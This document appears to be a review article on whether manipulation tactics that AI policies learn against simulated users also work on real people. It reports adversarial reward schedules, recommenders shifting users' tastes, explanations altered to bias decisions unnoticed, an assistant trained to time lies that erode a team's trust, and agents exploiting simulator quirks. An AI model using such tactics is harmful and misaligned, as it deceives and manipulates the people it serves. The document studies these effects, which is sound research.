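# Testing influence strategies found in simulation on human participants

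## Why test on people a tactic that worked on simulated users?

Recommender systems, chatbots and other programs that interact with people improve by learning from their reactions. Real reactions are slow and expensive to collect, and a half-trained program can do harm while it collects them, so developers often train and test on simulated users instead. A simulated user is a program that responds in place of a person, for example by clicking on a film suggestion or replying to a chat message. Researchers often find that software trained this way, including recommenders and language models, learns to steer its simulated users. Some of the tactics are familiar from human life, such as flattery, urgency or withholding a reward, but they may not work on real people, and finding out requires evidence from real people.

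Early simulated users followed statistical patterns or hand-written rules, as *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) recounts. A rule-based simulator might start from a goal, such as booking a table, and work through the steps towards it. Later simulators were neural networks fitted to records of what users had done, and the newest are large language models told to play a customer or a patient. According to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), hand-written rules are transparent but require domain knowledge, while fitted networks need plenty of data and are harder to interpret. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on recommenders built around language-model agents and found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024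 to 24.7% in 2025. It lists the calibration of those users among the field's unresolved problems.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that brought more reward. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) applies this framework to a recommender. The state is the user together with their history on the service, the action is the item shown, and the reward is the user's feedback. A transition function describes how the recommendation changes the state. Because the state includes the user, a recommendation can influence them. It can bring reward by suiting the user as they are, or by changing them into someone who will yield more reward later.

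*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because the people who hold them engage more heavily. A recommender can shift people's preferences without anyone intending it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of an online shop whose recommender does this to raise sales. A rising score also doesn't show what caused it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away. The remaining readers like the stories better, so the recommender appears to have improved.

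### A recommender that moved its users

The experiment by Carroll and colleagues shows the whole process in miniature. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and each item of content as a direction too. Engagement is high when the two point the same way and negative when they point apart. At each step the recommender fills a feed with some mix of content, and the user picks an item with a probability proportional to

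(share of that item in the feed) × exp(β × engagement).

The number β sets how reliably the user picks what suits them. When β is high, the user nearly always picks the best match, and when it is low, the picks are close to random.

Using a model adapted from economics, the team had each user's tastes drift towards whatever would be convenient given the feed they expected. Users expected the next feed to contain more of whatever was most common in the last one, so a recommender could shift their tastes by filling the feed with one kind of content. Users started at around 130° on the circle, and β had two local peaks, a low one of 1 at 80° and a high one of 4 at 270°. Moving users to 270° increases engagement because they choose consistently there.

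A policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement moved users' tastes away from where they started and gathered them in one region. A myopic policy, which considered only the next choice, had a weaker effect in the same direction. Under a random feed, most users would have drifted towards the other peak. The long-run policy did better on the usual measure, total engagement, with 7.49 against 5.71 for the myopic one. The order reversed when the same picks were scored by users' initial tastes, with −0.08 for the long-run policy and 1.99 for the myopic one. Adding a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have had under a random feed lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score by initial tastes to 6.21.

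Every user in this experiment was a program, because the researchers had to know each user's true preferences to check the method, and nobody can read those off a person. They write that they cannot guarantee the results would carry over to real users, and that they chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment shows that the incentive exists and that an ordinary learning algorithm will follow it, but it does not measure how far real people's tastes would move.

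The paper includes a small transfer test between two simulations. A company can't run unlimited trials on its real users and would have to rely on a model fitted to their records. So the team fitted a neural network to 7,500 recorded sessions and trained a recommender on it. They scored the recommender on the sum of three engagement measures, based on users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes a random feed would have produced. For the recommender without a penalty, the fitted model predicted a score of 7.17, about twice the 3.36 it received with the original simulated users. The penalised recommender still scored higher. However, the team had given the fitted model the correct rule linking tastes to choices, which nobody knows for real people.

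### A human weakness or a flaw in the simulator

A policy that learns to steer simulated users may be exploiting a weakness that real people share, or a quirk of the simulator's code or language model that no person has. The training score looks the same either way. Carroll and colleagues' recommender arguably relied on both. People may well come to like what a feed keeps showing them, but the experimenters built the pull at 270° into the simulation.

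*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a customer-service agent against a language model playing the customer, with the model's randomness turned down to make its replies predictable. The agent's reward climbed faster and higher than it did against a more varied version of the same customer. When a different language model played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The paper attributes this to the agent having learned to exploit the original model's predictable phrasing, for example with prompts that draw out extra hints.

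Testing a tactic on a different simulator takes little effort, but it shows only whether the tactic works on another program. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose chat assistant against a language model told to play a user, and the assistant's average grade in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In a study with 283 participants, which covered only writing tasks, people preferred it to the untrained version 50.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. A second assistant, trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, was preferred to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. The training rewarded good answers, so the study did not test manipulation, but it does show that a large gain in simulation can disappear with real people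 and that the simulator's training data matters.

One reason is that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators in the role of customer across 165 service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more uniform than the people and showed less frustration, and the service agent succeeded more often with them. More capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully. Because simulated customers show less frustration, they are a poor test of pushy tactics, which can annoy real people.

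### Four possible outcomes

A tactic transfers if it moves real people in the same direction as it moved simulated users. Transfer is one of four possible results.

| | Moves people | Does not move people |
|---|---|---|
| **Moves simulated users** | Transfer. The simulator got the direction of the human response right; the size is still open. | The policy probably exploited a flaw in the simulator, unless the human test was too weak to detect a real effect. |
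| **Does not move simulated users** | A missed tactic. People respond to something the simulator lacks, and a check run only in simulation would have raised no alarm. | The tactic is probably weak in the form tested. This says little for the simulator, since one that never reacted to anything would agree too. |

Research tends to overlook tactics that work on people but not on simulated users. A policy learns only the tactics its simulated users reward, so it doesn't learn these, and testing its learned tactics on people cannot reveal them. Finding them requires testing on people a few tactics that the simulation rated as useless, or ones that salespeople and psychologists already know.

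There is reason to expect some tactics that worked on simulated users to work on people. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran published psychology and management experiments with language models as the participants. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Some of the failures may have occurred because the original findings were wrong, and the rest occurred because the model responded differently from people.

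Researchers have several routes to an answer:

- In a replay, they run the policy learned in simulation on human participants without changing it.
- They can instead extract a tactic from the policy and vary it alone in a controlled experiment.
- A company can run an A/B test, which assigns users of a live service at random to two or more versions.
- Off-policy evaluation avoids a new trial altogether and estimates, from records collected under an old policy, how a new one would have done.

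### How large is the effect?

Two tactics can both transfer to real people even if the simulation predicted one effect much more accurately than the other. The effect ratio measures this accuracy by dividing the effect on simulated users by the effect on real people. Suppose a shop adds a countdown clock to its checkout page. Among simulated shoppers, the clock raises the share who buy from 20% to 44%, a gain of 24 percentage points. Among real shoppers, it raises the share from 20% to 28%, a gain of 8 points. The effect ratio is 24 divided by 8, or 3, so the simulation overstated the effect threefold. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the simulation understated the effect, and a negative ratio means the tactic had opposite effects on simulated users and real people. When the human effect is close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and unstable, so reporting the two effects side by side is better.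 Overstatement seems to be the common error with language models. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, the models often showed larger effects than people had, and sometimes showed significant effects where the original study had found none.

The human half of the ratio is harder to get. If the shop compared customers who happened to see the clock with customers who did not, the first group might already have been keener to buy. Random assignment lets chance decide who sees it. *Rethinking the pros and cons of randomized controlled trials and observational studies* explains that in large samples this generally balances the groups on both measured and unmeasured traits. A remaining difference in sales can then be put down to the clock.

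The estimate is still subject to chance, and a confidence interval indicates how much. With about 390 real shoppers in each group, the 95% interval around the 8-point gain would run from roughly 2 to 14 points, and it would narrow with more participants. Even if the simulated figure were exact, the effect ratio could then lie anywhere from 1.7 to 12. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that intervals computed this way in many valid studies would contain the true effect 95% of the time on average. The 95% therefore describes the method over the long run, not any single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of research on how people interpret statistics, found that a high proportion of readers overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true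 value.

An interval also helps readers avoid reading too much into a null result. Suh and colleagues reported a win rate of 50.6%, with an interval from 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant could therefore be slightly worse than its untrained version, or it could win almost 55% of the time. The data rule out a gain on the scale of the one in simulation, but not a small one.

### Choices, opinions and preferences

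Tactics also differ in whether they affect people's choices, opinions or preferences. The countdown clock changes a choice, because someone buys who would otherwise have left. A persuasive chatbot may change an opinion, meaning what a person says they believe when asked. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person wants or believes. Carroll and colleagues' recommender produced such a shift in its simulated users. Much of the evidence from human participants concerns only choices, which are the easiest of the three to record.

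Preferences are hard to infer from choices, even with months of data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that behaviour depends on the options a person has at the time, and that when a system keeps learning, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about its users or changed them. Even a lasting change in behaviour does not prove that preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a service that underestimates how much a user likes a category and therefore seldom shows it. A temporary campaign puts the category in the feed, the user responds, and the recommender updates its estimate and keeps showing it. The user's behaviour has changed permanently, but their taste may have been the same all along. In that model, the change lasts only if the recommender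 learns from the responses.

People's opinions can change and then change back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary shift. A questionnaire given straight after a conversation would record the shift but not the return.

A better test holds the situation constant. When preferences can't be observed directly, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how people act in a fixed decision context. In an experiment, people who were exposed to the tactic and people who were not would be offered the same options, after a delay and with the system no longer choosing what they see. If the two groups still chose differently, a preference shift would become the more plausible explanation.

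## What happened when policies trained on models of choice were run on people?

The clearest tests of learned policies on people come from small laboratory games, such as choosing between two squares on a screen a hundred times. The simulated user in these games is a statistical model fitted to records of people playing, and researchers can count how often real players did what the policy was trained to make them do. The learned policies moved people in the intended direction, though by less than predicted from the models where the two can be compared. The learning may not have been necessary, because a hand-written algorithm based on a psychological hunch did about as well in the same game.

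### An adversary trained on a copy of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built policies to steer people in three games. They called these policies adversaries, although they trained one of them to make a game fairer. Training on people directly would have taken far too many rounds of play, so they worked in four steps:

1. People played the game under ordinary conditions, with nothing trying to steer them.
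2. The team fitted a recurrent neural network to the records. A recurrent network carries an internal state from round to round, a running summary of what has happened so far, and this one used the summary to predict the player's next choice.
3. They froze the fitted network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary received a reward whenever the network did what the team wanted players to do.
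4. They ran the finished adversary on new people.

In two of the three games, the network was still used during the last step. It no longer made choices, but it updated its internal state from each person's play, and the adversary used that state to decide what to do next. An error in the model could therefore spoil the result both by teaching the adversary a tactic that doesn't work on people and by giving it a wrong prediction, mid-game, of what a particular person was about to do.

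In the simplest game, people chose between a square on the left and one on the right. They saw a smiley face if their choice earned a cent and a sad face if it did not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, because paying only for the target would have made the task trivial. Players never learned of rewards assigned to the square they did not choose.

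The team fitted the network to 484 people's choices and ran the adversary on 157 other people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The network chose the target 76.4% of the time, and the people chose it 70% of the time. A player with no preference would choose it 50% of the time, so the effect was 26.4 percentage points in simulation and 20 in people. The policy transferred, but the simulation overstated its effect by roughly a third (an effect ratio of about 1.3).

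Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the training data may have differed from the people they tested. The way they chose the adversary may also have contributed. They trained adversaries under 18 combinations of settings, scored each at nine points during training, and kept whichever version did best against the network. If the network mispredicts people's choices in some respect, this procedure favours an adversary that exploits the error.

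Another experiment in the paper shows how small the overstatement can be when the model is nearly right. The team generated choices with Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a network to 1,000 of these artificial players, trained an adversary against the network, and then ran the adversary on the Q-learners. The network chose the target 73.8% of the time and the Q-learners 73.4%, an effect ratio of 1.02. The selection procedure was the same, but the network had little error for it to exploit. The players in training and testing also did not differ, so this result fits both explanations of the human shortfall.

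To learn the adversary's strategy, the team watched it play against the network fitted to people. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other square, where they used up the quota without the player seeing them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. When the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

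One simulated player tended to alternate between the squares. After getting nothing from the non-target square, this player usually returned to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the non-target square for that turn. All these tactics come from simulated games. The 70% among people is the result of all the tactics together, and the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

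### Badly timed signals and a game of trust

The second game was a go/no-go task, which measures how well people hold back a habitual response. Players saw 350 shapes one at a time. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of the total, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary could choose where the rare shapes came in the sequence but not how many there were, and it had no information about the individual player.

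The team fitted the network to data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Players made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary, 23% more than the 9.5 made under random order. The adversary spread the rare shapes through the game but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Bunching them all at the end would probably have backfired, because players would have had to stay alert only for a short stretch.

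The team recruited the random-order players before the adversary's players, which weakens this comparison because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The team also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary caused some people to make that many errors, excluding them hid part of its effect.

The trust game had higher stakes for the player. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give any number of them to a trustee played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor gave, and the adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Investors tend to invest more in the round after a good return, so a greedy trustee has to return enough to build trust and then stop before the game ends.

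Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had played a game with random repayments, and trained two adversaries on it. They rewarded one for its own total earnings and tested it on 209 people. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. If a player invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to get them to invest more. It earned significantly more than random repayment did.

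The other adversary was rewarded for ending the game with equal earnings, and it played against 155 people. When a player invested 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with roughly 20. Small investments made equality impossible, because an investor who hands over 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. This adversary therefore also repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either random repayment or the greedy adversary did.

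Both trustees did slightly worse with people than with the network, as also happened in the two-square game. The same method, fitted to the same 232 people, produced one policy that exploited investors and another that shared with them. Both worked with people, so successful transfer from simulation does not in itself indicate that a policy is harmful.

### When the model of the player is wrong

The adversary trained on Q-learners behaved differently from the one trained on the human data. In the first half of the game, it gave out only a few rewards on the target square and none on the other. This was enough to keep a Q-learner choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. The adversary used up the remaining rewards towards the end.

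Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each adversary against the network fitted to the other's data. The adversary trained on the human data got the network fitted to Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time. The one trained on Q-learners got the network fitted to people to choose it 58.1% of the time. These rates are 5.2 and 8.1 percentage points above a 50% baseline, compared with gains of 23.8 and 26.4 points for the matched adversaries.

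Both swaps took place in simulation. Nobody ran the Q-learning adversary on people, so 58.1% is a forecast of how they would have responded. The 70% result shows that people can be steered in this game. But if the forecast is about right, a team that trained its policy on a textbook learner and then tested it on people would have found a small effect, and might have concluded that people are hard to steer. When a policy trained on a poor model fails on people, the failure is little evidence of what a better policy could do.

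A model can also be accurate on the data it was fitted to but wrong in the situations an adversary creates. In step 1, people play under ordinary conditions. The adversary then searches for whatever unusual sequence of events produces the most reward, which may take the model into situations its training data never covered, where its predictions are guesses. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their method depends on avoiding this problem, called extrapolation error, and they kept their networks small for this reason. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the network for the human two-square data had ten units and the one for the trust game had three.

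If people don't respond as predicted, they also propose adding the new human data to the old, refitting the model, training a new adversary and testing again. They conjecture that this would often converge on a policy that works. Because each human test would then become part of the training, a final check would need people who had not contributed to any earlier round.

A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a two-option game in which one option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switched after 50 trials. Although Centaur's training data included a similar game, in some simulated runs it chose the first option between 40 and 60% of the time, apparently at random and regardless of reward. A policy that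 steers choices through rewards would learn nothing useful from such simulated choices, and the tactic would look harmless in simulation.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square game and the 484 records that Dezfouli and colleagues used to fit their model both came from a public contest. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit schedules of rewards that would bias people towards one of two options over 100 trials, with exactly 25 rewards on each option. They wanted to know whether using quantitative models of choice, which they called "choice engineering", influences people more effectively than using psychological rules of thumb, which they called "choice architecture".

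Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed every reward in advance, or a dynamic program, which assigned rewards based on the player's earlier choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules satisfy the rule of 25, far too many to test on people, but a computer can search among them using a model of the player.

The announcement included a forecast, with a simulated Q-learner as the player. A naive schedule put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end, and the Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%. A schedule optimised for a different model of human choice, called CATIE, reached only 53% on the same Q-learner, less than the naive schedule. Dynamic programs showed a larger gap, with 70% for the matched model and 52% for the mismatched one, so in simulation optimisation beat the naive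 schedule only when it used the right model of the player.

Two 2025 publications report the results with people, and they seem to disagree. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. *Beyond intuition*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, identifies the best schedule as one based on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model named for the tendencies it combines. Ori Plonsky, who co-wrote the paper, designed CATIE with Ido Erev. The CATIE schedule did better than schedules based on Q-learning, so CATIE, which had served as the wrong model in the 2019 forecast, turned out to describe people better than Q-learning did.

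Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that a dynamic program called RaCaS beat every other entry, static or dynamic. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The program contains no fitted model of choice. One of its designers writes in *Behind RaCaS* that it grew out of informal trials in which colleagues clicked through test schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy predictable patterns and will stay with an option to follow one.

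RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, rewards clicks on the target in a regular rhythm. In the first 11 trials, every second click on the target earns a reward. The gap between rewards then grows in stages, until only every fifth click is rewarded between trials 41 and 60, and it shrinks again towards the end. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until the player has gone back to the target. The program places the other option's 25 rewards where a player committed to the target is unlikely to find them, and leaves any remainder for the last trials.

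The two papers are probably describing different parts of the contest. Dan and Loewenstein had announced separate competitions for static and dynamic entries. In the tests reported by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the two versions of RaCaS were about 5 points ahead of the best static schedule, which places that schedule at about 65%. Both papers' conclusions hold if the CATIE schedule won the static competition and RaCaS won the dynamic one. The press release doesn't mention the two competitions, so someone who read only that would think CATIE had beaten every other entry.

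Even so, RaCaS's lead over the best static schedule does not show that hunches work better than models, because only RaCaS could react to the player. In the 2019 simulations, letting a model-based schedule react raised its result from 64% to 70%, a gain about as large as RaCaS's lead. A fairer comparison is with the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, which was based on a fitted model, also reacted to the player, and reached 70% in the same game.

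| Schedule | Player | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, static | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Optimised for Q-learning, static | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Optimised for CATIE, static | Simulated Q-learner | 53% |
| Optimised for Q-learning, dynamic | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, dynamic | Simulated Q-learner | 52% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, dynamic | Network fitted to people | 76.4% |
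| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, dynamic | 157 people | 70% |
| Best static entry in the contest | People | about 65% |
| RaCaS, dynamic | 262 people | 69.8% |

The adversary and RaCaS were never tested on the same group of people, so the table doesn't show which is better. Chance alone could hide a real difference. Judging by the effect size Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, individual results under RaCaS had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the adversary's 157 players varied as much, the 95% interval around their average would run from about 67% to 73%, and the effect ratio for that experiment would then be between roughly 1.2 and 1.5.

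The RaCaS team also entered static schedules based on simple intuitions. One was that people rarely switch right after a reward, so a reward placed on the other option at that moment will go unseen. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the best of these schedules reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner. AlphaGalileo reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition alone. That may be true of them as a group, but the best one seems to have been within a point or two of the winner.

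Learned policies could also be compared with a stricter baseline than 50%, such as the fixed schedule that a few researchers wrote from common sense. Measured against 50%, that schedule had an effect of about 14 points on people, and the adversary had an effect of 20. By this comparison, which is again between different groups of people, the fitted network and reinforcement learning together added about 6 points.

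Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute RaCaS's success to people's attraction to regularity, and they argue that models based only on learning from rewards can't account for it. If they are right, training on such models would miss regularity as a tactic. However, RaCaS also hides the other option's rewards, as the learned adversary did. Players who seldom tried the other option found little there when they did, which gave them an ordinary reason to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this feedback loop and acknowledge that they can't separate the possible psychological causes. A version of RaCaS that hid rewards in the same way but gave the target's rewards at irregular intervals would help isolate the effect of regularity.

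The bias cost players very little money. RaCaS players earned an average of about 25 rewards, no better than choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options earned 28, and the rest earned 24.6. At a cent per reward, the difference was about 3 cents. People may explore more, and be harder to steer, when a wrong choice costs them more.

### How a reward schedule takes hold

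Counting choices shows that a schedule works but not how it changes the way a person responds. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial schedules in the two-option and go/no-go tasks using recurrent networks of only four units, small enough to analyse geometrically. For any event, such as choosing an option and getting nothing, they could calculate where the network's preference would settle if the event kept repeating. This resting point is called an attractor because it draws nearby states towards it.

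In the two-option task, the resting point after no reward moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversarial schedule. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing the option, as the paper's units suggest, the probability rose from about 44% to about 75%. A player who repeatedly got no reward from an option would ordinarily lean slightly away from it, but under the adversarial schedule would usually keep choosing it. This would explain how an adversary can reward the target only occasionally and still keep the player choosing it. The go/no-go task showed a similar reversal. George and colleagues conclude that the schedules reshape the whole pattern of a person's responses rather than nudging one choice at a time.

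People differed in how far they moved. A player's initial resting point predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. The 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent at the start. Based on this, the paper proposes an audit that would fit a small network to each user's records on a service, find the resting point after no reward, and flag users whose resting point has drifted outside the normal range.

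The fitted network may shift even if the player's way of learning stays the same, because an adversarial schedule changes the events it is fitted to and their order. Testing the same people afterwards on an ordinary schedule would show whether the change had lasted. An auditor would also need records from users whom nobody had tried to steer, to know the normal range.

### Explanations and teammates

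Rewards for clicking on squares are a narrow way to influence people. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried the same approach on the explanations that accompany an AI system's advice. Each participant judged one of four things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each case, they saw an AI recommendation and a display of how much each feature, such as a person's age or occupation, had contributed to it.

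The team collected decisions from 272 people. For each task, they fitted a neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then adjusted the explanations until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to support it. In the income task, for example, they adjusted explanations so that people would judge men to be high earners and women low earners. New participants then saw the altered explanations, while others saw the output of LIME or SHAP, two standard methods of explaining a model's predictions.

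The altered explanations made people's decisions less fair between groups, but not on every measure. Li and Yin compared false positives and false negatives across groups in four tasks. The gap in false positives grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives grew significantly in the political bias task. The toxicity task showed only a marginal change in false positives. Each task produced some sign of the intended effect, but only three of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level.

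The network did not have to predict individuals well for this to work. For political bias, it predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the four tasks, yet that task gave the strongest statistical result. A model that captures a general tendency can be enough to shift an average. The training data may also have helped, because some of the 272 people had seen explanations with features randomly hidden or exaggerated. The network therefore had some evidence of how people react to distorted explanations and had to extrapolate less.

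Li and Yin also used the method to help people. They adjusted explanations to encourage users to accept the AI's advice when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. This test is weaker evidence than the harmful version because Li and Yin recruited its participants separately, whereas in the harmful version they randomly assigned people to altered or standard explanations.

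They report that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the altered explanations, since participants rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Participants were not asked whether someone had tampered with an explanation, and some might have suspected it if they had been. Still, the ratings suggest that a company could not rely on satisfaction surveys to detect this kind of influence.

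In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three students played a trivia game in a group conversation with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. In each round, the students decided how much weight to give one another's answers and the assistant's. After ten ordinary rounds, a policy trained on a model of how trust develops in a team chose when the assistant would give a wrong answer. The policy had to balance the immediate damage from a wrong answer against the trust the assistant would lose for later rounds.

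The study compared two models of trust, one fitted to data from earlier play and the other adapted from cognitive psychology. The 13 teams under the policy based on the data-driven model scored significantly lower than in the ordinary rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams under the policy based on the cognitive model also scored lower, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The summaries of the paper and of the 2026 version of *Learning to Lie* nonetheless describe both as effective. With only 12 teams, the result for the cognitive model is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that it did no harm.

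The data-driven policy also did significantly more damage than the cognitive one, which suggests that the choice of model mattered. But the two policies had different reward formulas and planned over different numbers of rounds, so the models may not account for the whole difference. Every team played ordinary rounds before an attack, and none kept an honest assistant throughout, so tiredness or harder questions could have lowered some scores. No team played with an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random moments, so it is unclear how much the learned timing contributed.

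Teams responded to the deception by giving the assistant's answers less and less weight during the data-driven policy's attack, but they still lost points before their trust had fallen far enough to protect them. Musaffar and colleagues then gave records of the games to several language models and asked them to distribute the weight in place of the team. The models' scores also fell significantly under attack, so testing the policy on language models instead of people would have revealed the danger in this case. However, the models had access to the teams' chat logs, so some of their judgement may have come from the people they were replacing.

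## Do dialogue strategies that win over simulated listeners win over people?

In the two-square game, a policy could only grant or withhold a cent. A policy that persuades through conversation can also bargain, explain, flatter or repeat itself, and the other party can object or leave. A simulated listener (a simulated user whom a policy tries to persuade) therefore has to match people in many more ways than a model of clicks does. Several teams have tested the same strategies on simulated listeners and on people. The effects often differed in size, and in some studies the strategies also ranked in a different order.

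### Early bargainers, traders and sales agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people and used most of them to train a neural network to imitate human bargainers. This network then served as the simulated partner.

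The team improved on plain imitation in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a copy of the imitation-trained network bargained with the original, which was kept fixed, and learned from the scores it earned. In planning, the program drafted ten possible messages at each turn, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

| Version | Score against the imitator | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
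|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The version with both improvements was the best in simulation but came third of four with people. It scored 2.9 points more than the imitator in simulation and 0.1 points less with people. About 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, compared with 6% of the imitator's. According to Lewis and colleagues, it tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

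Lewis and colleagues still conclude that pursuing a goal works better with people than imitation does. When failed negotiations are left out, the combined version averaged 8.0 points against 6.2 for imitation. But its stubbornness helped cause those failures, so leaving them out makes the tactic look more effective than it was.

The program also often opened a message by agreeing and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. In the human data, messages that began with agreement usually came near the end of a negotiation, and the other side rarely bargained further. The team suggests that the program learned to use agreement to get an offer accepted.

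The order held up better in a test using Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players trade resources. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a trading policy trained by reinforcement learning won 53% of its games against three automated players, while a player trained on human dialogues won 27%. Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, then tested five bots against people, with three copies of the same bot in each game. People won two of 11 games against the bots that used reinforcement learning and four of nine against those trained on human dialogues.

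The result is in the same direction as in simulation, but a couple of games could have changed that, and Keizer and colleagues call their 62 games too few for strong claims. They also tested hand-written arguments, such as pointing out that a trade would let the other player build immediately. People won four of 15 games against bots that used these arguments and five of 17 against similar bots that did not, which is almost no difference.

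A simulator can also overestimate performance on one measure and underestimate it on another. In *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014) trained a sales agent to steer customers towards one of five cameras, rewarding it for making the sale, satisfying the customer and keeping the conversation natural. They based their simulated customer on only 34 recorded sales conversations. One version of the agent could use framing, which here means describing a camera in emotionally charged words, and another could not.

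In simulation, both versions beat an agent that acted at random. With 13 people playing customers, the version with framing still beat the random agent, but the version without framing only did about as well as it. That version's simulated advantage had come largely from customer satisfaction, which the simulator overestimated. The simulator also underestimated how often the agents would make the sale, especially the one that used framing.

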